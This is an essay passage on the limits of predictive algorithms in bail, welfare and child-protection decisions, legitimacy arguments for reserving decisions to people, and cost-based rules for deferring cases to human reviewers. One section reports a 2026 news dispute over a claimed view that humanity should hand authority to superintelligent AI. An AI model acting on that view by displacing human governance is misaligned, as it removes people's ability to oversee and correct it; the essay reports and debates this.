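Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) also point out, in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, that an optimisation compares only the options its designers put in. Simple reminders reduce missed court dates, according to research cited by Wang and colleagues, but a system built to choose between release and jail would never recommend sending one.

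### Forecasts that change the outcome

A lender forecasts that an applicant has a 20% chance of default and charges her a higher rate to cover the risk. At the ordinary rate, her chance would have been 10%, but the larger payments raise it to 20%. The lender's records will show that the forecast was accurate.

Wang and colleagues describe the same mechanism in bail, where a high risk score can lead to a higher bail amount, which can make reoffending more likely. In Allegheny County, a high score brings a family more scrutiny, which makes the county more likely to remove a child, and removal is one of the outcomes the tool predicts.

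Intervention can also hide a risk. One hospital model gave patients with asthma a low risk of readmission because doctors had often put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the score to send such patients home would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes will not reveal these effects, because the action has already influenced the outcome. To detect them, the benefits office would need to handle some claims the same way whatever their scores, much as it could use a random sample of reviews to compare the model with its officers.

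### Populations, errors, challenges and gaming

A score can fail when an institution uses it on people unlike those in the training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, is based on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so the usual thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

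Even with suitable data, much of life is hard to predict. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. A 2021 study measured 0.63. Liu and colleagues add that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. A newer model that reads clinical notes or case files may do better, but those records cannot include later events, such as a job loss. This unpredictability counts against any decision that depends on an accurate forecast, including one made by a person.

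Error rates differ between groups partly because of arithmetic. Take 1,000 self-employed claimants, of whom 200 are overpaid, and 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are. The model flags 200 of the self-employed and 100 of the employees. In each group, half the flagged claims are overpaid and the model finds half of all the overpayments, so by these measures it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 100 of the 800 correct self-employed claims (12.5%) and only 50 of the 900 correct employee claims (5.6%). Unless the model is perfect, no adjustment can equalise all of these rates while the groups' true rates of overpayment differ. The best-known case is COMPAS. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) recounts that ProPublica journalists found its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, although the score satisfied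 other definitions of fairness.

People also need a way to challenge mistakes, and that takes staff time. The office would need 450 extra hours a month if 5% of the 9,000 claimants whom no officer reviews made complaints and each complaint took an hour. Institutions that don't provide this time can do great damage. The Dutch authorities used a predictive algorithm in a welfare-fraud system that wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many on the basis of incorrect data. Wang and colleagues report that the parents had no recourse, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal.

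The last objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. COMPAS includes a questionnaire on whether defendants agree with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal", and a defendant can easily guess the safer answer. A proposed American score for allocating kidneys had a worse problem, because it ranked patients by the years of life they would gain from a transplant. People with kidney disease therefore had a reason not to protect their kidneys, since kidney failure at a younger age would improve their chances of getting a transplant. This incentive was one reason the score was rejected.

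Wang and colleagues argue that technical fixes cannot remove any of the seven problems, though they suggest some partial remedies. The prospects vary a good deal:

| Problem | What engineers can do | What they cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Poor proxy | Change the target | The new target is usually a proxy too |
| Prediction without effect | Run trials and estimate effects | Whether need or benefit should come first |
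| Different population | Retrain on recent local cases | Missing outcomes for people never released or never lent to |
| Unpredictable lives | Collect better data | Chance and future events |
| Unequal errors | Choose which rates to equalise | The conflict between the rates |
| Costly challenges | Use a simpler model | Somebody still has to hear the challenge |
| Gaming | Drop answers that are easy to fake | People's incentive to adapt |

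Differences between populations are the easiest problem to fix, at least where outcomes become known quickly. Changing the target can also help a lot, as the health study showed. Wang and colleagues object that a system repaired in these ways moves away from what they call predictive optimisation and loses the appeal of being cheap and ready-made. That warning is useful to buyers, but if an office's system works, the office need not care whether it still fits the definition.

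"Against Predictive Optimization" reports at least partial evidence of each of seven problems in all eight systems it examined. However, some of that evidence came from similar applications, and the paper did not assess human decision-makers for the same problems. The results are a good reason to make developers justify their systems, but they don't show that an office would do better without a model.

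### A better model or more staff

An institution could also spend its money on reaching more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two options for programmes that look for people in need. Let *β* be the share of the population that counts as worst-off, and *α* the share that staff can screen. The value *V* of the system is the share of the worst-off whom staff screen. *R*² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. The *prediction-access ratio* is then

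PAR = (gain in *V* from a small rise in *α*) / (gain in *V* from an equal rise in *R*²).

If the ratio is 2, one more percentage point of screening finds twice as many additional people in need as one more point of *R*². An institution should therefore expand screening if a point of screening costs less than twice as much as a point of *R*². If a point of screening costs £30,000 and a point of *R*² costs £20,000, screening costs 1.5 times as much, so the money should go to staff for more screening.

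In a simplified model with normally distributed outcomes and errors, the ratio is at least 1 when predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation, the worst-off group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and staff can screen no more people than that group contains. Better prediction matters most when an institution has almost no predictive ability or when its system is already close to perfect.

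To test this on real data, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used records of 274,515 German jobseekers, covering 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on the earlier years to predict how long people would stay unemployed, and tested it on 2015. It explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for this kind of prediction. About 15% of the periods lasted over a year, the German legal definition of long-term unemployment.

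Out of 1,000 jobseekers, about 150 would become long-term unemployed. Screening the 100 predicted to fare worst would find 42 of those 150, and screening 250 would find 84. To find three-quarters of them, the employment service would have to screen about 400. The researchers also tried a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. It reduced the system's value by only 1% to 8%, a loss an office could make up by screening some more people.

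These results assume that screening someone who does not need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job advice, but a fraud review can delay an honest claimant's money. The benefits office therefore has more reason than the German service to pay for accuracy, and less reason to expand its reviews.

Waiting for better data also has a downside. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner who learns more about each person over time while some people drop out because the harm has already happened. Among tenants at risk of eviction, for example, the most vulnerable are the easiest to identify and the first to lose their homes, and those who remain are harder to rank. The ranking can therefore get worse even as predictions for individuals improve. In the model, high inequality or a large budget favours acting early.

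### Questions to ask before building

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose three questions to settle whether an institution should use a predictive tool at all:

1. Can it turn some of the decision into a prediction problem, with data that include both a measure of what it cares about and information that predicts it?
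2. If so, does the model fit the values of the people involved, such as impartiality?
3. Does the institution understand the longer-term consequences, including how conditions may change?

They call these validity, value alignment and reliability. The order is important because a system can pass a fairness test while predicting the wrong target. The health algorithm could have predicted costs equally well for both groups and still underestimated Black patients' needs.

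Validity has several parts. Recorded overpayments have *face validity* for the benefits office because they look like a sensible measure, but this is a very weak test. To test *convergent validity*, the office could check whether they agree with thorough audits of random claims. Comparing them with another team's findings would prove little if both teams looked hardest at the self-employed. *Discriminant validity* means that the measure is unrelated to things it should have nothing to do with, such as how well a claimant writes English. *External validity* means that the results hold outside the original study's setting.

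A measure has *predictive validity* if it forecasts a related event. Researchers defended the Allegheny tool on this ground by showing that children it scored as at higher risk of removal from home were also more likely to need hospital care for injuries. This is better evidence than another count of removals, because injuries, unlike removals, are not decided by the county.

A model for suspending payments at the benefits office would fail the test of optimising the right thing, because the office's data do not show what happens to people whose payments stop.

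### The proxies people use

People who make decisions use proxies too. A judge may take a defendant's manner as a sign of danger, and an employer may take a degree as a sign of ability, without writing it down. Narayanan draws on a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom, which describes how administrators make policy. They rarely agree on goals first, and instead compare particular policies and settle on one they can accept, even if for different reasons.

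Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the health algorithm because it had a known target and gave every patient a score. The same fault would have been much harder to find in the unrecorded judgements of hundreds of doctors, which is an argument for using software.

Lindblom thought administrators had good reason to leave their goals unstated. For example, people often find out how much they value speed over accuracy only when they choose between actual policies. An objective fixed in advance may produce results nobody would have chosen. Narayanan warns that the choice of objective may fall to engineers, who have no authority to make it and may pick whatever is easiest to model. He gives the example of organ transplants, where algorithms have put more weight on total benefit than on other moral considerations, apparently with little public debate.

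One remedy is to combine predictions with categories that people can understand and argue about. Wang and colleagues point to the first American COVID-19 vaccinations, which went to older people partly because age predicted the risk of death, and to health workers partly to recognise the danger they had faced.

The benefits office could also try out several objectives before committing to one. It could rank the same month's claims by the chance of an overpayment, by the money at stake, and by the money at stake less an allowance for hardship to the claimant. Officers could draw up a fourth list by their own judgement. The managers could then look at who appears on each list and decide which lists they would be willing to defend.

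## Which decisions should stay with people however accurate the machine

Suppose the benefits office has solved every problem discussed so far. Its model predicts overpayments better than any officer, trials have shown what a suspension does to a claimant, and the managers can defend their objective in public. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists would still object to letting the software suspend anyone, because they think a decision can be accurate without being legitimate. Some laws already ban particular uses of software or require a person to decide, but they don't settle which decisions ought to be reserved for people.

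*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) describes *legitimacy* as the property a coercive public procedure needs to exercise authority over people rightfully. Some theories judge legitimacy by results and others by procedure, and the two can conflict. In an example from *What is legitimate decision support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022), a majority votes to deny a minority access to education and health insurance. The result is oppression even if the vote followed a proper procedure. Danaher wants both to count, and points out that if only results mattered, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate.

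Anyone who wants to reserve some decisions for people, however accurate the machine, needs to argue that how a decision is made matters as well as its result. If only results mattered, the most accurate system would be the best choice for every decision.

### The non-delegable core

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, give an explicit list. They call the decisions on it the *non-delegable core*, and a decision belongs there if it does any one of the following:

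- determines fundamental rights
- exercises coercive power
- has irreversible consequences
- requires moral judgement about the circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance.

They define fundamental rights as those in existing constitutional and human rights traditions whose violation nobody can adequately remedy afterwards. Their examples of decisions that should stay with people are a single welfare determination, a bail decision and a child protection referral.

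Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Governing authority is legitimate only if a person or institution bears responsibility for using it, and others can sanction, remove or overrule them.
2. Engineers can log, inspect and audit software, but software cannot bear responsibility.
3. For decisions in the core, rules written in advance do not settle the case, so the people who wrote the rules have not made the decision.
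4. A person therefore has to make it, however good the software is.

Engin and colleagues require this person to be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", so supervising from a distance or checking outputs afterwards is not enough. The person must answer for the decision and have authority that can be traced in an unbroken chain to the public, through the level of government responsible for the service. A reviewer who lacks the power or ability to contest the software's output does not qualify. Nor does a second AI system that checks the first, because it cannot bear responsibility either.

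The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. A sufficiently good machine might weaken his argument, but it would not affect that of Engin and colleagues, who take no position on whether people judge better than machines. They expect better machines to worsen the problem they describe, because people find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, an individual officer has the same reason to stop checking.

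Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government progressively removes human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, to establish who was accountable.

The third step in the argument is the weakest. To answer the objection that it is enough for people to write the rules, Engin and colleagues rely on the claim that no rule could have specified the case. Of their four criteria, only the one about moral judgement guarantees this. A fine for parking on a double yellow line, for example, is coercive, but a council can write the rule for it almost completely in advance.

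For the other three they have to rely on the first premise, which an institution can often satisfy from a distance. In their own account of government before algorithms, a minister answered to parliament for every decision made under the minister's authority, including many that the minister never saw. They could reply that an official was present for each one, but it is unclear what that adds when the rule leaves nothing to judge and the minister already answers for the result.

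### A parking fine, a suspension, a child and a prison sentence

Engin and colleagues leave it to specialists to draw the exact boundary in fields such as welfare and criminal justice. Applying their criteria to four decisions shows how much work remains:

| Decision | Fundamental right at stake? | Coercive? | Can the state undo it? | Does it need moral judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | No | Yes | Yes, with a refund | Rarely |
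| Benefit suspension | Sometimes, if the claimant cannot pay for food or housing | Arguably | It can repay the money but not restore a lost tenancy | Sometimes |
| Removal of a child | Yes, family life | Yes | Only partly | Nearly always |
| Prison sentence | Yes, liberty | Yes | No | Usually |

The criteria need a threshold for how serious the coercion or the loss must be. Without one, parking fines are reserved for people just as prison sentences are, because meeting one criterion is enough. Yet few drivers would feel wronged if a computer issued a £70 ticket without an official present, as long as they could get a mistaken one cancelled. Requiring a decision to meet all four criteria would let machines issue parking fines, but it would also let them decide many benefit suspensions, including some that cause people to lose their homes.

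A test of degree sorts cases better than a fixed list of decisions reserved for people. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes assessing a rule by individualisation, uncertainty and harm. A parking fine involves little uncertainty or harm, while removing a child from their family can involve a great deal of both. Suspending payments might inconvenience a claimant with savings but seriously harm one who needs the money for rent. To apply this test, though, the office would have to estimate the harm to each claimant, and managers under pressure to save money could lower those estimates more easily than they could ignore a fixed list. High uncertainty is also a reason to delay a suspension whether the decision is made by software or by an officer with no more information.

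Some crimes carry a mandatory prison sentence, so after a conviction the judge has no discretion over the term and a lookup table could supply it. Many people would still want a judge to pronounce the sentence, perhaps because they think a person about to lose their freedom is owed a hearing before somebody who has to face them. That reason concerns how the defendant is treated rather than the quality of the decision.

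The effect on the benefits office depends on whether the core covers favourable decisions. "A single welfare determination" could include paying a claim, in which case the office would need ten times its present capacity. If the core covers only decisions against the claimant, software can go on paying 9,000 claims a month, and the office can suspend only as many people as its officers have time to consider. That limit would prevent a manager from turning 1,000 reviews into 1,000 suspensions by editing a configuration file. This reading is also more sensible, since paying a claim is hardly coercive. But automatic payment can still do some harm, because the office may later demand an overpayment back.

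### Participation, autonomy and domination

Danaher's argument is about whether people can understand and take part in decisions that bind them. He adapts it from the philosopher David Estlund, who examined the case for rule by experts. If legitimacy depends on good outcomes, and some people know better than others how to reach them, those people should apparently hold power. Estlund rejects this partly because the experts may be unable to justify their decisions in terms that everybody else can follow. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place:

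1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits participation and comprehension.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

He considers software that selects taxpayers for investigation. He argues that people need to be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every technical detail, and that it would not be enough to tell them it finds likely tax evaders. Commercial and government secrecy often prevents this scrutiny. Even the programmers may not know exactly why a learned model gives a particular output, and the model may be hard to separate from layers of other software from many teams.

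Danaher has a good argument against opaque procedures, but an officer acting on a hunch she cannot explain is opaque too. Burgess's 21-factor parole score is far easier to understand than an opaque model or a hunch. So is the one-page decision tree for German jobseekers, which worked nearly as well as the full model. A benefits office could meet much of Danaher's demand by using a simpler model and publishing it, without reserving any decisions for officers.

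Danaher concludes that people have to weigh the loss of comprehension and participation against the benefits of algorithms, rather than simply resist their use. Accuracy therefore still matters. Tax agencies, for example, are often short of staff, and software can find evasion that they would miss. It might also protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases, although its designers can build in biases of their own.

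Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, start from autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life:

1. Political power is legitimate only if it has support from processes that themselves depend on citizens' autonomy.
2. Some algorithmic systems hinder those processes.
3. Those systems can therefore conflict with democratic legitimacy.

Their examples include PredPol, which marks likely crime locations on a map for police, and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used social media data to target political messages. They also criticise the view that a government is legitimate whenever it does what is morally right, because that view gives no role to what citizens believe. If they are right, a machine would not have legitimate authority just because it always found the morally correct answer.

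The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory includes a "tough luck" test, which requires that citizens be able to regard a public decision that goes against them as just bad luck. A claimant picked for review by lottery could probably do so, even if a computer ran the lottery. A self-employed claimant could not if picked by an officer who distrusted the self-employed, or by a model trained on such officers' files.

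Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, uses a conception of freedom from republican political theory. On this view, a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The argument can be put as follows:

1. People are unfree if they live under power that they do not control, even if nobody uses it to interfere with them.
2. The developers and operators of AI systems in areas such as health care and public administration hold this sort of power over the people affected.
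3. Those people are therefore less free.

Maas calls this condition *domination* and traces it to three causes. Developers and operators make the important decisions, the systems' opacity leaves gaps in accountability, and wider social structures make it hard for other people to challenge those decisions. Explaining a model or consulting a few claimants would not be enough to end it. Maas proposes "design for non-domination", which also takes legal, political and economic arrangements into account.

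Putting an officer between the software and the claimant could leave all three causes in place. The vendor would still control the model, and the officer might become a second master over the claimant. The domination would lessen if claimants could challenge decisions and have them reconsidered (*contestation*), and if the public had some control over the rules. Claimants need these protections against officers as well. The arguments from participation, autonomy and domination therefore limit how an institution may decide, whether it uses a person or a machine, but only the accountability argument requires people to make a certain class of decisions themselves.

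### A right to a better machine

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* that automated decisions can satisfy administrative law. Engin and colleagues cite it in discussing what they consider the strongest objection to the non-delegable core, which is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept all of this, but reply that it improves what the system does and still leaves nobody to answer for it.

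A claimant may not find that reply convincing. If software made the decision, she might be able to find out exactly which data led to her suspension and have a mistake corrected for everyone in her position. An officer can in principle be sanctioned, but most officials who make an ordinary misjudgement are not.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four possible grounds for such a right: the accuracy of decisions across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the lack of individual consideration or reasoning in machine decisions, and harm to society. He finds that none of them justifies the right in general. Machine decisions rest on many human choices about design and data, so a demand for a human decision is a demand for human involvement at a particular time, after the machine has classified somebody. Huq thinks supporters of the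 right have not shown why that timing should matter so much.

He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In the statistical sense, a risk score is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens. If *Y* is 1 for an overpaid claim and 0 for a correct one, and *R* is the score, then for every score *r*

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*) = *r*.

If scores are well calibrated, 30% of claims scored 0.3, for example, should turn out to be overpaid. A right to calibration alone would be weak. If 10% of all claims are overpaid, an office could score every claim 0.1 and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help anyone identify the overpaid claims. The right Huq proposes is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality.

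Individual appeals to human reviewers can even increase the number of mistakes. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical case in which most complaints about school grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. Suppose a system gives 1,000 grades and 50 are wrong. Ten of the wrongly graded students appeal, along with 90 whose grades were right. If the examiners correct nine of the ten mistakes but also raise 20 of the correct grades, the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 61, and the extra marks go mainly to wealthy families. The article recommends reviewing the performance of the whole system as well as individual cases.

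Refusing a more accurate system also harms people. If people make mistakes in a share *e*ₕ of cases and a machine in a smaller share *e*ₘ, reserving *N* decisions for people leads to *N* · (*e*ₕ − *e*ₘ) extra mistakes. Suppose that each month officers wrongly suspend 12% of 1,000 claimants and the software would wrongly suspend 8%. Keeping the decisions with officers would then wrong 40 more people a month. If even a quarter of the reduction in jailing from the New York bail simulation were real, leaving the forecasts to unaided judges would keep many people in jail who could safely have gone home. Huq mentions a case in Flint, Michigan, where community pressure led the city to give up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. People took over the choices and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

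Engin and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, saying that a state fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives. They do not say how many extra mistakes would be too many.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that human failings do not by themselves justify automating decisions. In their view, decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh, and automation relies too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. The objection about data is somewhat weaker now that language models can read letters and case notes. The moral objection still stands, and Huq accepts part of it. He would keep machines out of decisions that require ethical judgement and decisions where there is no suitable outcome to predict, such as assessing an employee's work when no good measure of its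 quality exists.

Huq agrees with Engin and colleagues about moral judgement, but not about welfare and bail. Engin and colleagues reserve both for people, while Huq includes welfare determinations and the predictive part of bail among the tasks machines can feasibly do.

Separating the forecast from the judgement resolves much of this disagreement. The chance that a defendant will miss a court date is a forecast, and the New York evidence favours the model. How high that chance must be to justify jailing somebody who has not been convicted is a moral question that no amount of accuracy can settle. The benefits office likewise has to decide how strong its suspicion must be before it stops someone's rent money. Managers can set that threshold once, in a published rule, and take responsibility for it. An officer is needed when the managers could not foresee a claimant's circumstances, and before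 the office imposes a loss it could not later put right. This approach reserves fewer decisions for people than the non-delegable core does, but it avoids having to explain why a person must issue a parking ticket.

### Governing a society and completing a task

A larger version of this argument became public in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills attributed this to people familiar with the company's internal discussions. As with the point about extra mistakes, the reasoning is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters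 compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

Leaders of rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" were ones to turn over to AI, but that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

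Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Amanda Castro, Newsweek, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the issue to autocracy, which would be wrong even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently. Estlund makes a similar objection to rule by experts. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his previous remarks.

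Amodei complained mainly that the Axios report confused governing a society with completing a task. According to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

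On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) explains that the immediate concern was AI that improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. He also said that elected governments must shape AI's future. But people can control a system without making each of its decisions. A government could follow all of Burnham's proposals and still let software suspend benefits, provided that officials could see what the software was doing and stop it.

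Amodei's distinction is useful, but a benefit suspension does not fit neatly on either side. It resembles a task because the office has set a goal and the software carries it out. For the claimant, though, it is an act of government, because she chose neither the goal nor the system and may have no other income. A passenger in a self-driving car, by contrast, chooses the destination and can travel another way.

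Who sets the goal, and who can change it, may matter more than who carries out the last step. If elected politicians set the rules for suspending benefits, managers publish the threshold and claimants can contest the result, software that applies the rules is mostly completing a task. But software that resets the threshold every month to recover the most money is making policy about how many honest claimants should go without payment, even if an officer signs every letter.

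## Dividing cases between machine and person

When elected politicians have set the rules for suspending benefits and managers have taken responsibility for applying them, the benefits office still has to decide whether to pay, review or suspend each of its 10,000 claims a month. If the managers are willing to put a number on the harm from each kind of mistake, they can work out which action has the lowest expected harm for each claim.

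### The cheapest action for each claim

Suppose the managers price an overpayment at £1,000 and the suspension of a correct claim at £4,000, which covers the harm to the claimant as well as the office's paperwork. Paying a correct claim costs nothing, and neither does suspending an overpaid one. If *p* is the chance that a claim is overpaid, the expected costs in pounds are

paying: 1,000*p*

suspending: 4,000(1 − *p*).

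With only these two actions, the office should suspend a claim when 1,000*p* is more than 4,000(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.80. This threshold is the cost of acting wrongly divided by the combined cost of the two errors, here 4,000/5,000. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, credit the general formula to a 2001 paper by Elkan.

Now add review. An officer's time costs £50 a claim, and she is wrong about 10% of the overpaid claims and 10% of the correct ones. Her mistakes do the same damage as the software's, so the expected cost of a review is

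50 + 0.1 · 1,000*p* + 0.1 · 4,000(1 − *p*) = 450 − 300*p*.

The office should review cases where *p* is between about 0.35 (450/1,300) and 0.96 (3,550/3,700). Below that range, paying is cheaper than reviewing, and above it, suspending is cheaper.

| Chance of overpayment | Pay | Review | Suspend | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | £100 | £420 | £3,600 | Pay |
| 0.50 | £500 | £300 | £2,000 | Review |
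| 0.80 | £800 | £210 | £800 | Review |
| 0.98 | £980 | £156 | £80 | Suspend |

A review saves the office the most, £590, at 0.80, where the other two actions are equally bad. At 0.98 the officer's review makes things worse on average, because she would wrongly release a tenth of the overpaid claims.

The two limits can differ widely when one error is much worse than the other. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same comparison to a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. It weights a missed hot day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction that the river is safe should go to review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction that the river is too warm only when that chance is above 33%.

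### Too few officers

Suppose 2,500 claims a month fall between 0.35 and 0.96, but the officers can review only 1,000. Time spent on one claim is then unavailable for another, which adds a cost beyond the officer's pay. If the managers put that cost at £200, a review costs 650 − 300*p*, and the range worth reviewing narrows to about 0.50 to 0.91.

Claims scoring between 0.35 and 0.50 are now paid without a check. The change is more serious for claims between 0.91 and 0.96, which the software now suspends without review by an officer. Of every 100 claimants at 0.93, seven have claimed correctly, and they lose their review because the office is busy. At a charge of £590, the range of scores reviewed by officers disappears and the software settles every claim. The software therefore decides more cases when the office is overloaded, even though no manager has chosen to trust it more.

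The managers can find the right charge by raising it until only 1,000 claims remain in the range. Ranking claims by how much a review is expected to save would select the same 1,000, and Yu and colleagues prove that this is the best use of a fixed number of reviews. The ranking depends on what the software may do with claims that officers don't review. If it may suspend them, officers should start with the claims nearest 0.80, since suspending the very riskiest without a review loses little on average. If it may only pay them, a review saves 1,300*p* − 450, which rises with *p*, so officers should start with the riskiest.

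A fixed charge is crude, because a review costs little on a quiet Monday and a lot in a backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how it should move. In their model a language model answers a stream of questions and can send any of them to a queue for human experts. The cost of each round is

*c*(hold) · *B* + *c*(exp) · *A* + *c*(err) · (1 − *A*) · (1 − *Y*).

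*B* is the number of cases already waiting, *A* is 1 if the new case goes to the experts, and *Y* is 1 if the machine's answer is right. The three *c* terms are the penalties for keeping a case waiting, for an expert's review and for a wrong answer. The best policy sends a case to the experts when the expected penalty for a machine error is higher than the combined penalties for the review and for the delay it causes to later cases. As the queue grows, the machine answers cases that would have gone to the experts when the queue was short.

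Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so their model probably overstates the value of review. An office that pauses payments while cases wait, as DWP does, would also need to set a high penalty for waiting, since a claimant in the queue is already short of money. Research on changing workloads is fairly new. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly learned deferral rules from stored data, even when they included limits on workload.

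### Officers who accept every flag

The calculation so far relies on an officer who is right 90% of the time, whatever the software has told her. More generally, let *a* be the share of overpaid claims that she wrongly pays and *b* the share of correct claims that she wrongly suspends. A review then costs

50 + 1,000*ap* + 4,000*b*(1 − *p*).

An officer who accepts every flag suspends every claim that reaches her, so *a* is 0, *b* is 1, and the cost of review is 50 + 4,000(1 − *p*). That is always £50 more than letting the software suspend the claim. At *p* = 0.50, the managers expected the review to cost £300, but it costs £2,050. Paying the claim without review would have cost £500. With officers like this, the office would do better to stop reviewing flagged claims and return to the single threshold of 0.80.

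The formula also gives a minimum standard for officers. At *p* = 0.80, paying and suspending both cost £800 and a review costs 50 + 800(*a* + *b*), so review can be worthwhile only if *a* + *b* is below about 0.94. An officer who decided by tossing a coin would have a total of 1, which is above that limit. The office cannot assume that its officers meet the standard, because people often behave differently once they have seen a machine's recommendation.

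Yu and colleagues derive a similar condition for accuracy. Review improves it only if the reviewer is right more often than the model *on the cases sent for review*. For their river data, the break-even point was about 93%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have reduced accuracy. An office therefore couldn't tell whether review improves accuracy by comparing its officers with the model across all claims.

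### From the reject option to learning to defer

In the 1950s C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can guess at a smudged letter or *reject* it and leave it to somebody else. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and a constant *c* for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.1, it should answer when it is at least 90% sure. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow derived the trade-off between errors and rejections on the assumption that the true probabilities were known, and Fumera and colleagues later found that the rule does badly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

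Chow's rule ignores how well the person who receives the rejected cases will decide them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the kind that lacks pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model should pass doubtful cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. A doctor's bias against a group of patients is likewise a reason to send the doctor fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues call their method *learning to defer*, and prove that it reduces to Chow's rule when the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

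The loss in learning to defer belongs to the whole system of model and person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write it as

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ ℓ(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*)) · **1**{*r*(*x*) = 0} + ℓ_exp(*x*, *y*, *m*) · **1**{*r*(*x*) = 1} ].

Here *x* is the case file, *y* the truth, *h*(*x*) the model's answer and *m* the expert's. The *rejector* *r* is 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if it defers, and **1**{…} is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the expert's mistakes and time on the cases it passes on. For the benefits office, ℓ would be the £1,000 or £4,000, and ℓ_exp would add the £50.

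If every error costs the same and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max over *k* of P(*y* = *k* | *x*),

which means when the expert is at least as likely to be right about this case as the model's best guess.

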